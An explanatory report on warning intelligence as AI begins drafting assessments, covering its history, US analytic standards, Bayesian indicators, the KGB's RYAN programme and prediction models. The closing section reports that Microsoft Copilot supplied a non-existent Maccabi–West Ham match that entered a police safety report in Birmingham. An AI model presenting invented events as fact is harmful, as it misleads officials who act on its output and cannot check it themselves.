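# Warning intelligence when AI systems write the assessments

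## What warning is for, and what machines now write

Warning intelligence is analysis meant to tell government officials of a coming danger early enough for them to act. The danger has traditionally been a military attack, though governments also want warning of revolutions, terrorist plots and economic shocks such as the oil crisis of 1973. Intelligence agencies gather information from spies, intercepted messages, satellites and public sources. Analysts work out what it means and write an assessment, which is a judgement about what is happening or likely to happen, stated with its evidence and uncertainty. In this report, an "official" is the person who receives the assessment and decides whether to move troops, alert an ally or wait.

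Until recently, people wrote all of these assessments. Language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to read, summarize, reason and write, now do some of the drafting. In April 2026 the deputy director of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. A machine-generated assessment is one that an AI system writes with no human author, even if a person checks it afterwards. It can look exactly like an analyst's work. Whether it does the same job depends on what warning is for, which intelligence professionals had debated for decades before AI could draft assessments.

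### Who warns whom

Cynthia Grabo, a strategic warning analyst for the US Department of Defense for thirty years, traced the specialism in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) to the Cold War crises of the late 1940s, above all the Soviet blockade of Berlin. During those crises, small groups of analysts began to list the things a foreign power would probably do before starting a war, and then watched for them. These indicators are observable signs that should appear more often if a feared event is coming than if it is not. Examples include mobilization and the army's requisitioning of civilian transport. North Korea's attack on the South in June 1950 surprised the agencies, and policy-makers even more. Within weeks the United States had an interagency Watch Committee, which met at least weekly and lasted 25 years. A National Intelligence Officer for Warning later took over direction of the national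 effort.

The committee was never the only source of warning. Watch officers staff alert centres around the clock and flag anything abnormal in the incoming traffic, and most warnings reach officials through the daily briefings and publications that analysts already produce. Grabo thought the earliest sign of trouble might well come from a specialist in an obscure subject who notices an oddity that means nothing to analysts on the crisis desk. On this account, the best warnings come from people who have followed a problem for months and can connect a new report with an earlier one.

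In a live crisis, hardly anybody has time for that. Reports arrive faster than analysts can read them, foreign newspapers go untranslated, and the people writing summaries rely on memory because they cannot go back to the files. The appeal of a machine that reads everything is most obvious in these conditions.

### Strategic, tactical and anticipatory

Strategic warning is notice that a danger is growing, given weeks to years ahead and without an exact time or place. Tactical warning is notice that a particular attack or event is imminent or under way. Grabo distinguished the two by what the recipient can still do. When tactical warning arrives, the enemy's forces are already moving or can no longer be recalled, so military commanders can react but political leaders have almost no time to deliberate. Strategic warning leaves time for countermeasures and occasionally for averting the threat.

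Jack Davis, writing for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center after the attacks of 11 September 2001, distinguished tactical from strategic warning mainly by how specific the threat is. In his account, tactical warning aims to block a particular incident, while strategic warning helps officials decide on their general level of preparedness. They have to make that decision because resources are limited and tactical warning may not come.

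A country can have strategic warning without tactical warning, or the reverse. German commanders in 1944 had ample strategic warning of an Allied invasion of France and had prepared for it, but Allied deception still gave the Normandy landings tactical surprise. Lacking strategic warning is more dangerous, because nobody tells the collectors where to look, and officials may ignore or misread a tactical warning that does arrive. Grabo's example is Pearl Harbor, where the Americans did not make full use of reconnaissance forces that could have searched for the Japanese task force.

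Anticipatory intelligence is the wider search for new trends and possible events that nobody has yet asked about. Analysts doing this work start with something odd and ask what it might lead to, whereas warning analysts start with a feared event and look for signs of it. Technology is the usual example. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan-Riekhof and Lin, 2026) argues that once a new technology is in circulation it may be too late to shape its uses or prepare for its effects, so leaders need notice while it is still emerging. The paper calls this strategic warning, and the two activities do overlap, since a trend that anticipatory work turns up this year may be on a warning analyst's indicator list the next.

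### Four accounts of what warning is

The idea that intelligence exists to be used comes from Sherman Kent. He left Yale in 1941 for the research branch of the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime American intelligence agency. There, according to a CIA paper on his career, he cajoled professors into working in teams, meeting deadlines and satisfying "action-oriented customers". Harold Ford recounts that after the war Kent asked how the country could avoid another Pearl Harbor. He answered in a 1949 book, which Davis (1992), in *Analysis and Policy*, called probably the most influential ever written on American intelligence analysis.

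The opening chapter of Kent's *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*, "Intelligence Is Knowledge", divides intelligence into descriptive (how things stand), reportorial (how they are changing) and speculative-evaluative (what they may become) elements. Warning belongs to the speculative-evaluative element. An AI system that condenses a thousand cables into two pages has described and reported, but its summary is a warning only if it also contains a judgement about what may happen next, in a form that an official can use.

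Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) showed how a government can have the right information and fail to use it. A signal here is a piece of evidence that points to the real danger, and noise is the mass of evidence that points elsewhere. In 1941 several American agencies held some of the signals, but other evidence suggested that Japan would move south or into Siberia. Bureaucracy delayed some reports, security rules restricted the circulation of others, and no one at the centre put the signals together. After the attack the signals looked obvious because everyone knew which evidence had mattered.

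The book's foreword raises a different worry, "a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely". A machine that searches every agency's files could help a great deal with scattered pieces of information, if the security rules let it see them. It would help much less with the obsession if the people who set its questions kept asking about the familiar dangers.

Grabo's own contribution was to insist that a warning is a judgement and that it has to reach the official it is meant for. It is a judgement because the facts never settle what an adversary intends. Analysts can count its tanks, but how it means to use them depends on its goals and the risks it will run, and they have to reach a view on that today because tomorrow may be too late. A warning is also useless if only the analyst recognizes the danger. Grabo wrote of the official, "He not only must be warned;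 he must know that he has been warned". He must also trust those who warn him enough to act. Proctor (2024), in a monograph for the National Intelligence University, builds the same requirement into a theory of warning in which intelligence services communicate threats and opportunities in order to prompt a response.

Richard Betts's *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) argued that no reorganization can prevent strategic intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous, judgement is ambivalent, and the reforms that follow one disaster decay before the next. The usual remedies also create new problems while solving old ones. Betts's notes give two examples. A Senate committee traced the failure over Cyprus in 1974 partly to decision-makers who preferred the latest raw reports to finished analysis. In October 1973, before the Arab attack on Israel, warning indicators were disregarded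 because they contradicted finished analysis that played down the chance of war. A rule telling officials to trust the finished analysis would have helped in 1974 but done harm in 1973.

Betts's claim that some warnings are certain to fail is about the long run of cases. It does not show that any particular failure was unavoidable, so it does not excuse one. The CIA's review of *Enemies of Intelligence*, a later book by Betts, summarizes the practical advice: officials should expect an occasional disaster and stop demanding analysis that is both honest about complexity and unambiguous.

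Grabo and Betts disagree about the main cause of warning failures, and the answer affects how much AI could help. Grabo reported that most historians blame misperception and faulty analysis. If that is right, a better analyst, human or machine, should prevent more surprises. Betts blamed the major failures mainly on the psychology of leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. In that case better assessments achieve much less, and they may achieve less still if officials cannot call in the author and ask questions. Some failures probably fit each account. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article from the US Army War College, sets out Thomas Mahnken's model of warning as a chain that runs from an enemy's action through collection and analysis to the decision-maker, in which a break at any link is enough for warning to fail.

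### The rules a written assessment must meet

American agencies have written rules for the analysis link. They grew out of two inquiries, one into the attacks of 11 September 2001 and one into the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. McMahon (2024) describes how Congress then passed a law, the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, that made a designated person or office responsible for the integrity of analysis. The result was Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US agencies.) Under the directive, which replaced a version of 2007, analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It must also follow nine standards of analytic tradecraft, the working rules by which analysts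 weigh evidence, state uncertainty and consider alternatives. In plain words, they tell the analyst to:

1. Describe the sources and methods behind a judgement and how good they are, including any chance that an adversary is deceiving the collectors.
2. State how likely the event is and how much confidence the evidence deserves, and explain where the uncertainty comes from.
3. Keep reported information apart from assumptions and from judgements.
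4. Consider other explanations and other outcomes, especially where an unlikely event would have large effects.
5. Address what the reader needs to know and what follows from it.
6. Put the main message first and argue for it clearly, acknowledging information that cuts against it.
7. Say whether the judgement has changed since earlier assessments, and why.
8. Be as accurate as the information allows, and do not dodge a hard judgement for fear of being wrong.
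9. Use maps, charts or images where they convey something better than words.

ODNI staff review samples of finished work against these standards and report their findings to Congress. An ombuds hears analysts' complaints about bias or politicization, which means slanting an assessment towards what officials want to hear.

The directive covers every analytic product of the US agencies, however it was drafted, so a machine-generated assessment has to meet all nine standards. Several of them nonetheless presuppose a human author. The accuracy standard requires that the message a reader receives be the one "the analyst intended to send", but a machine-generated assessment may have no analyst who intended anything. The uncertainty standard requires a statement of the analyst's confidence in the basis for a judgement. A language model can easily produce such a statement, but only testing can show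 whether the confidence it expresses is reliable.

Readers can check some of Directive 203's standards from the page alone, such as whether the main message comes first or whether the text mentions an alternative. They need facts from outside the document to check whether a source deserves trust or whether the judgement is right. A fluent draft can therefore appear to meet much of the directive and still be wrong. This was also true of drafts written by people, but writing fluently used to take effort.

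### What AI systems now produce

Intelligence agencies were using AI well before it wrote reports. Ewbank (2024) described the CIA using it to sort incoming material, translate and transcribe, and one example is a platform called OSIRIS. These tools supply material to a person, who then writes the assessment.

The next step became public on 9 April 2026, when Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He was speaking at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington nonprofit concerned with technology and national security.

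It is unclear how much of the work the machine did, because accounts of the speech differ. Politico called the document the agency's "first-ever autonomous intelligence report", a phrase repeated in OODA Loop's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze intel from human spies*. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* used the stronger phrase "fully autonomous", and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reported that no human had taken part. But SCSP, which hosted the speech, called the report "AI-assisted" in its summary of the day, *AI+Intelligence Summit*, and that term leaves room for a human author.

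*The Silent Revolution* (Legaltech Monitor, 2026), an attendee's account of the speech, described the report as a milestone for the Directorate of Operations. That directorate runs the CIA's spies, and its reports typically pass on what a source said, while a separate directorate of analysts writes the finished assessments. Turning a case officer's notes into a clean report is useful, but it is a much smaller task than judging whether a war is coming. No other account of the speech mentions the directorate, so it remains unclear which kind of report the machine wrote.

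The CIA has not published the report or disclosed its subject, the model that wrote it, the material the model had to work from, or who read it. Nobody outside the agency knows whether a person reviewed the text, whether it contained a warning, how well it met the standards in Directive 203, or whether it proved right. The date is also uncertain, since Ellis spoke of a recent event and Defense One's account appears to place it in 2025. The disclosure shows that the CIA has tried this and is content for people to know, but it is no evidence of the report's quality.

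Ellis said the CIA intends to build AI "coworkers" into all of its analytic platforms within two years. They will draft key judgements, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards and flag trends for analysts to review. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," Ellis said. That seems at odds with having AI draft key judgements, because a key judgement states the conclusion of an analyst's thinking. People already disagree about what analysts should still do themselves. Ellis expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

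In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, CIA director John Ratcliffe (2026) said in June that the agency would take "smart risks" and correct course as it went, and that only people can decide which path to follow. He also reported nearly 400 technology acquisitions in six months, whereas buying and clearing one new tool had often taken three years or more. The two-year schedule therefore looks realistic.

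Among other American agencies, the Defense Intelligence Agency has a tool called ChatDIA, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which works from satellite imagery, already labels its machine-generated reports. At the SCSP event, Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive, urged agencies to let analysts experiment widely but keep unrefined machine output away from policy-makers.

Public evidence from Britain is thinner. Semafor notes that MI6, the foreign intelligence service, was using AI by 2024, and its former chief Sir Richard Moore told the SCSP audience that AI shortens the time between picking up battlefield information and acting on it. The closest look at British warning practice is *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, a joint study by SCSP and the Alan Turing Institute. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) reviewed recent research and interviewed people in the British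 and American governments who produce or use models of conflict and instability. They found that people still did most of the warning work in both countries, with AI tools in a few bespoke roles, and they advised agencies to treat a model's output as a data point for the analyst, not as finished intelligence. Within a year Ellis had announced a machine-written report, but no British equivalent is publicly known.

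### Purpose and authority

Warning is meant to prevent surprise while there is still time to act. A machine-generated assessment does this if an official who relies on it learns of a danger sooner than they otherwise would, with enough time left to do something useful. Faster drafting helps only if drafting was causing the delay. It makes little difference when an assessment written in four minutes then waits two days for a reviewer, and an assessment gives no warning if the attack it describes has already been on the news.

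The success of a warning is hard to judge. Avi Shlaim, quoted by Betts, observed that a correct warning of war may lead the attacker to call off the attack, which makes the analysts appear wrong. Success can also be partial. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) places warning outcomes on a spectrum from full success to complete failure, which suits cases like Normandy, where the defenders knew an invasion was coming but were still surprised by it.

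A warning's authority is the set of reasons an official has to act on it. Officials need such reasons because they can seldom check the warning themselves. *AI and Expertise*, written by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name William Martin, says that decision-makers delegate observation and interpretation to an intelligence service that can go where they cannot. A warning can be believed without having authority, as when an official acts on a paragraph only because it sounds confident. Speakers at the SCSP event worried about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt.

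An official's reasons for trusting a warning can include its author's access to evidence, skill and independence. Access means that the author has seen relevant material that the official has not. An AI system has whatever access its operators give it, which may be far more than any analyst could read or may leave out the one restricted file that matters. Skill means drawing sound conclusions from that material, which a record of past judgements can demonstrate for a person or a machine. Independence means that the author would have reached the same conclusion had the official hoped for a different one.

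The last is answerability, which means that somebody must be able to explain the judgement, correct it and bear the consequences if it was careless. Balakrishnan and colleagues list a transparent chain of accountability as an advantage of warning done by people. Nobody can summon a language model before a committee or remove it from its post, so there is accountability for a machine-generated assessment only to the extent that some person has agreed to answer for it.

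## Choosing what to watch and which signs count

Before anyone can write a warning, someone has to decide which danger to look for and what would count as evidence of it. Analysts used to make both decisions knowing they could follow only a limited number of signs. AI systems can follow far more, which makes the choice of signs more important, because a meaningless sign can still alarm people when enough reports of it arrive.

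### From a feared event to a list of signs

Warning analysis begins with a question, and its wording matters. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a handbook for American military analysts, gives examples of bad questions. "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" assumes that the weapons exist, and "What is the status of Russia's air defense system?" is too broad. A question that analysts can monitor names an actor, an action and a period, such as "Will country A attack country B in the next month?"

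The next step is to identify the rival possibilities. Suppose that country A has moved three divisions towards its border with country B. It may intend to attack, to frighten B into a concession or to hold an exercise. *Indicators or Signposts of Change*, an online guide to the method, recommends listing separately the activities, statements or events that each possibility should produce. If A intends to attack, its field hospitals should be stocking blood. If A is holding an exercise, it should have announced an end date, and some units should start for home on that date. Troops near the border belong on all three lists, so they do not help analysts tell the possibilities apart. The lists are also useful when colleagues disagree about A's intentions, because they can still agree on which signs have appeared.

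Each indicator then needs a collector, which might be a satellite that passes over the depot, an agent in the ministry or a program that reads the provincial newspapers. Without one, analysts can't infer anything from a lack of reports, because the sign may have appeared without anyone noticing.

The sign must also come early enough to be useful. Conference slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2019), a body for people who assess insurance risks, rank indicators on a five-point scale of timeliness. Signs that appear during the event or less than a week before it rank lowest, and signs that appear more than six months ahead rank highest. An order to launch missiles is an almost perfect indicator of a missile attack, but it leaves officials little time to do more than take shelter.

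Finally, the list needs regular revision. Armies change their equipment and habits, and an adversary who learns which signs the other side is watching can hide or fake them.

### What a sign is worth

An indicator is useful only to the extent that it helps analysts tell the possibilities apart. If a sign appears as often in quiet months as in the months before an attack, seeing it should not change anyone's estimate of how likely an attack is, however sinister it looks.

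Bayes's rule, a theorem of probability, puts a number on this. *Theorem for Prediction*, a CIA article, gives the rule in a compact form:

R = P × L

P is the prior odds, the odds of the feared event before the sign appeared. L is the likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing the sign if the event is coming divided by the probability of seeing it if the event is not coming. R is the revised odds.

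Suppose the prior probability that A will attack next month is 2%, which is odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Suppose also that a certain sign appears in 60% of the months before an attack and in 10% of other months. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 10, or 6, so seeing the sign changes the odds to 6 to 49. The revised probability is the first number divided by the sum of the two, which is 6 divided by 55, or about 11%. An attack is now more than five times as likely as before but still improbable, because quiet months are so common that they produce most of the sightings.

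The sign's absence is also evidence, if a collector was watching for it. The sign is missing from 40% of the months before an attack and from 90% of other months, a ratio of about 0.44. Its absence therefore lowers the probability of an attack from 2% to about 0.9%.

With the same 2% prior, the invented figures below show how much signs can differ.

| Sign | Months before an attack | Other months | Likelihood ratio | 2% becomes |
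|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile speeches | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 2.4% |
| Cancelled army leave | 60% | 10% | 6 | 11% |
| Warheads leave storage | 20% | 1% | 20 | 29% |

In this example, hostile speeches come before nearly every attack but are almost useless as a warning. Warhead movement is the most valuable sign in the table, even though it usually isn't seen before an attack, perhaps because the attacker hides it.

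The percentages are hard to find. Few countries have started enough wars for anyone to count how often the sign appeared in the months beforehand, so the 60% is usually a judgement. The 10% is easier to count, but analysts who are picturing an attack can easily neglect it because they have little reason to study quiet months. An error in it can change the result considerably. If the sign appears in 20% of quiet months, the revised probability is about 6%, and if it appears in 5% of them, the probability is about 20%.

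*Bayes Theorem for Analysis*, another CIA article, argues that the rule suits strategic warning because there are often only two hypotheses, imminent attack or no imminent attack. Other problems are more complicated. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes trials of the method on three subjects. The analysts who ran them found the results less satisfying for the Middle East, the most complex subject, than for the other two. Still, the rule is useful even to someone who distrusts the exact figures, because using it requires the analyst to state how often the sign appears when nothing is about to happen.

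### The same report twice

Suppose a second report of the cancelled leave arrives the next day. An analyst who treats it as independent evidence multiplies the odds by six again. The odds become 36 to 49, and the probability rises from 11% to about 42%. A third report, treated the same way, would raise it to about 82%.

If the second report copies the first, all of this is a mistake. The copy would exist whether or not an attack was coming, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 11%. For any later report, the analyst has to ask how much more likely it is if an attack is coming than if one isn't, given that the earlier report exists. Some later reports are partly independent. A second observer may have heard about the leave from the same soldier but also seen full barracks on a Saturday. If that justifies a ratio of 2, the probability rises to about 20%.

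Analysts call the problem circular reporting. The Defense Intelligence Agency tells them to ask whether information is first-, second- or third-hand and whether a different kind of collection supports it. It also tells them to judge the information separately from its source, because an excellent source can openly pass on fourth-hand information.

AI systems can make this error on a larger scale. A language model that reads forty articles in nine languages may be reading one news-agency report forty times, and translation hides the copying from any program that looks for matching text. The model could also trace the articles to their common origin much faster than a person, but somebody has to tell it to do so before it counts the articles as evidence.

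### The Soviet search for a first strike

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new American administration was actively preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. The programme he launched to detect the preparations became known as RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Much of the evidence about it comes from East German secret police files. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, analyses these files alongside a KGB defector's account. The fullest description of RYAN's computer model is in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board in the United States, which a declassification panel released in part in October 2015.

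The KGB had started work on the model in the mid-1970s. The agency reportedly told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could no longer judge the strategic balance without one. The program dates from 1979, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*. Its database held more than 40,000 weighted elements, according to the American review cited in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*. These reportedly reflected the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees kept the data up to date.

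The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and expressed the Soviet Union's combined economic, military and political power on the same scale. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the KGB's specialists believed that a score of 60 would keep the Soviet Union safe from a first strike and that 70 would leave a desirable margin. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. If it dropped below 40, the KGB and the military were to inform the political leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security. A partly censored passage of the Board's report links a score under 40 to a pre-emptive Soviet attack within a few weeks. But the Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made plans based on the model, and it could not tell how much the scores influenced Soviet leaders.

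The Soviet score was a poor indicator of an attack because it would fall as the United States grew stronger, whether or not the Americans meant to strike. Nobody could have tested the weights against a real case either, because there had never been an American first strike. The Board suspected that Soviet leaders found the model credible anyway, because almost all of them had trained as engineers and it put a number on something very confusing.

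Alongside the model, the KGB and its allies searched the West for signs of preparation. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) lists signs in politics, the armed forces, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. Some are obvious, such as nuclear units dispersing from their bases. Others include an unusually full White House car park, former presidents arriving in Washington, blood donor campaigns, the mass slaughter of livestock and the closure of large museums. By May 1986 the list had 292 indicators, and the East Germans reported that they could cover 226 of them to some degree.

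Many of these things might well happen before a nuclear war, but they also happen at other times. Officials work late and cancel speeches during all sorts of crises, and blood services often need donors. In some entries, the KGB even described the innocent explanation as a disguise. A museum might close "under the pretext of repair work", and troops might stay in training areas on the pretext of an exercise. An officer who followed those entries could never treat an exercise as evidence against an attack. The catalogue has no list of signs that the West was not preparing to strike.

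Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer who co-wrote *Forecasting Nuclear War*, found no sign that the KGB or the East Germans had ranked or weighted the indicators. Some indicators reflected how the Soviet Union and its allies would have prepared for war themselves. The United States needed less preparation because about a third of its strategic nuclear forces were on permanent alert. A real surprise attack might therefore have produced few of the listed indicators, while an ordinary political crisis could have produced dozens.

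Military exercises made this worse. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which commanders moved to their alternative war headquarters and practised new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, notes that the wider manoeuvres included a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers. The Soviet Union responded by placing air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert.

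Moscow's demand for reports also damaged the evidence. In February 1983 KGB headquarters told its offices in NATO countries to report on RYAN every two weeks, even if they had found nothing. None of the political officers working on RYAN in London believed that an attack was close, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was wrong. The office still sent alarming reports to satisfy the demand. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who was secretly working for Britain, described a vicious circle in which headquarters was alarmed by the reports it had asked for and then asked for more.

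The instructions made alarming reports likely whether or not an attack was coming, so the reports lost most of their value as evidence. A report from another capital could also do little to confirm one from London, because officers in both places were responding to the same demand.

In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy director of KGB foreign intelligence, told his East German counterpart Markus Wolf that the indicators needed revision and that officers had to avoid falling for false ones. The programme grew anyway. Schaefer and colleagues report that the KGB created 300 posts for it and that monthly reports continued until April 1989. The KGB's *About Results of Intelligence Activities to Note Indicators* (1986), a report on signs of a surprise nuclear attack, included the consultations NATO governments held after the Soviet-American summit in Reykjavik, even though allies could be expected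 to consult one another after such a meeting.

Historians still disagree about how frightened the Soviet leaders were. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that some of them genuinely feared a first strike. Fischer gives more weight to Andropov's private remark in 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one.

American analysts also had trouble with indicators. Information from double agents showed that Soviet-bloc services were changing what they collected, but the Board found that nobody had connected this with the key indicators on the US warning list. Two American estimates in 1984 dismissed the Soviet talk of war as propaganda. Neither listed future signs that might overturn that judgement, although an earlier review quoted by the Board had recommended that estimates always include such a list. A frightened adversary and an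 aggressive one may both put their forces on alert, so a useful list has to include signs that distinguish fear from aggression.

### Raven Sentry and other prediction models

Statistical models could remove some of the guesswork by learning from past events which signs matter. Raven Sentry, for example, was a US military system that predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. Balakrishnan and colleagues, in their study for SCSP and the Alan Turing Institute, cite it as evidence of what AI could add to forecasting. They also mention a system built by Rhombus Power that reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Their evidence for both is press coverage, and they don't describe Raven Sentry's inputs or give an accuracy figure for it.

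An accuracy figure would need explaining, because it could mean the share of alerts that came before an attack or the share of attacks that came after an alert, and a system can do well on one while doing badly on the other. It would also need to be compared with how often attacks happen. In a district where insurgents attack on eight days out of ten, a program that predicts an attack every morning is right 80% of the time but gives the garrison no new information. Frequent attacks supply plenty of outcomes for testing a system, but a good record against them would be weak evidence that the same methods could predict an invasion, which a region may not have seen for decades.

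Balakrishnan and colleagues sort the existing models of geopolitical events into three types.

| Type of model | Output | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitical risk | An instability score for a country or region | Years; some developers claim two |
| Outcome of an expected event | A forecast of, say, an election result | Weeks to months |
| Location of events | Where troops may go next or violence may occur | Often a week or less, at most a few weeks |

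The models that forecast furthest ahead are the least specific. A risk score can cover the whole world, but most officials already know, for example, that Niger is likely to be less stable than Denmark. Models that predict locations can be much more precise, and their users apply them to small areas such as the Taiwan Strait. However, political leaders may have only days to respond by the time these models produce a result.

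One of the two obstacles to better predictions that the study describes is scarce and inconsistent data. Weather forecasters also have to predict rare events, but a cyclone is an extension of ordinary storms, which they know a great deal about. Wars and revolutions are rarer and less alike. Most collections of conflict data hold dozens or hundreds of cases, while the researchers would like tens of thousands. There is particularly little systematic data on what keeps a tense country stable, and without it nobody can say how often a warning sign appears and nothing follows.

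The other obstacle is that events can depend on one person's decision. Leaders may act on impulse, hide their intentions or listen to an adviser outsiders haven't noticed. The Arab Spring began after a fruit seller set himself on fire, and no agency would have had a reason to watch him. The researchers compare the achievable goal to tracking the tinder for a forest fire without knowing when someone will light it. They think AI is most promising for tracking indicators of risk and, after a shock, for quickly working out what might come next.

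They also propose giving analysts the results of many models to compare. This could expose a model's blind spots, provided the models use different data. If five models draw on the same database of news reports, treating their agreement as independent confirmation repeats the error of counting a copied report as independent.

### Signs that nobody listed

In April 2025 the same researchers found no AI system that could consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints with high accuracy. Language models have improved greatly since then, so that finding is dated, though the two obstacles remain. A better model can find more evidence in old records, but it cannot increase the number of wars that have happened or discover a decision that a leader has yet to make.

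Language models have made a bigger difference to watching for the signs. Older statistical models generally needed someone to turn events into numbers first. A language model can read a local news story, a shipping notice and a diplomat's cable, and judge whether any of them fits a loosely worded indicator such as "unusual activity at the prime minister's residence". It can do this for hundreds of indicators every day. It can also draft the list of indicators for each rival possibility, including the peaceful ones that the KGB left out.

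Balakrishnan and colleagues explain that analysts need not know beforehand which indicators to feed into a model, because the model can help show which ones matter. A language model can also compare this month's reports with last year's and point out what has changed. This brings warning closer to anticipatory intelligence and offers some protection against the obsession with familiar dangers that Wohlstetter described. The CIA's planned AI "coworkers" would do similar work, flagging trends for analysts to review.

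A search without a list will also turn up coincidences. Suppose a program tests 1,000 irrelevant signs against eight past attacks, and each sign appears in half of all months. About four of them will have appeared before all eight attacks by chance, but they won't help predict the next one. A system that examines more signs will find more of these coincidences.

The obvious remedy is to test a new sign on events that played no part in its discovery. *Bayes Theorem for Analysis* suggests replaying past crises with only the evidence available before anyone knew the outcome, and some of the officials whom Balakrishnan and colleagues interviewed proposed similar tests using Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Such tests work for a statistical model whose builders control its data, but they work badly for a language model, because its training data contains many accounts of what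 happened at Pearl Harbor. A fair test for a language model uses events that happened after its training data stopped, and few of those will be wars.

Analysts can also ask why a sign should come before the event. In Egypt, bread prices are known to be connected with unrest because the government subsidizes bread and people depend on it. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that oil matters more in Nigeria. A model trained on many countries can miss that difference, which a regional specialist would probably spot quickly. If nobody can suggest how a new sign might be connected with an attack, analysts can keep watching it, but they should give it a likelihood ratio close to 1 until it has predicted something.

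## Checking the sources behind a machine-written assessment

A language model can describe an event that never happened in the same prose it uses for real ones, so someone has to trace each statement to its source before anyone uses it to adjust the odds. The best-documented failure to do this concerns a football match in Birmingham, England. Police officers wrote the assessment using some material from an AI search, so it was not fully machine-generated. It was still a warning, because people with restricted information told a public body about a coming danger and the body acted on what they said.

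### The advice on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans

Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv at home on 6 November 2025. Birmingham City Council was responsible for the match's safety certificate and took advice from a safety advisory group, which includes the council, the police and other bodies. Two inquiries have since reconstructed what the police told the group. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) gives the preliminary findings of the national police inspectorate, which Cooke then led. The Home Affairs Committee, a committee of MPs, followed in February with *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

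West Midlands Police at first planned for Maccabi's supporters to attend. In early September the force received intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to arm themselves before the match, and both inquiries accepted that the risk of disorder was real. The force changed its mind about the visiting fans after 1 October, when one of its officers held a video call with Dutch police commanders about the violence around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. The force also read several official Dutch reports.

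- **7 October.** The advisory group met. The silver commander, the officer who plans the police operation, briefed it orally. Cooke found that briefing accurate in all important respects.
- **8 October.** The gold commander, who sets the overall strategy, wrote to the group's chair recommending a review of whether away supporters should attend.
- **9 October.** The chair replied that the proposal had met with challenge and asked for a "slightly more clear rationale".
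- **10 October.** The gold commander answered with a letter about Amsterdam. It described people thrown into the river and well-organized disorder aimed at Muslim communities. The Committee later learned that some of the letter's material came from an AI search.
- **16 October.** The group met again and heard a second oral briefing, which repeated none of the letter's inaccuracies. It advised that Maccabi's fans should get no tickets, and the chair told Aston Villa the same day.
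- **24 October.** After the Prime Minister and many others had criticized the ban, the group met to reconsider it. The silver commander had written a longer report for this meeting. It gave Maccabi's most recent match in Britain as one against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, which never took place.

The invented match reached the group eight days after the ban, so it cannot have caused the ban. The AI material in the letter of 10 October is harder to rule out as a cause. Cooke pointed out that the letter's inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation on 16 October. But two days before sending that letter, the gold commander had already asked the group to review the fans' attendance. Most plausibly, the AI search gave officers extra support for a position they had largely reached without it. The search may also have helped keep the ban in place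 on 24 October, when the chair wanted to reconsider the whole question.

### Which claims came from Copilot

Cooke compared eight statements in the report of 24 October with what Dutch police told his inspectors and with the official Dutch reports. The last column gives the origin of each statement, as far as either inquiry has published it.

| Statement in the police report | What Cooke found | Origin |
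|---|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | No such match | Microsoft Copilot |
| 5,000 officers policed the Amsterdam match | Dutch police said 1,200 | An officer's assumption |
| Over 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli army | Several sources run together and stated as fact | Not published |
| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted some individuals, not residential areas | Not published |
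| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Three recorded incidents involving flags | Not published |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One report of an assault on one driver | Not published |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan was thrown into a canal, apparently by a pro-Palestinian group | Not published |
| Several Dutch officers were injured | One officer lost some hearing | Not published |

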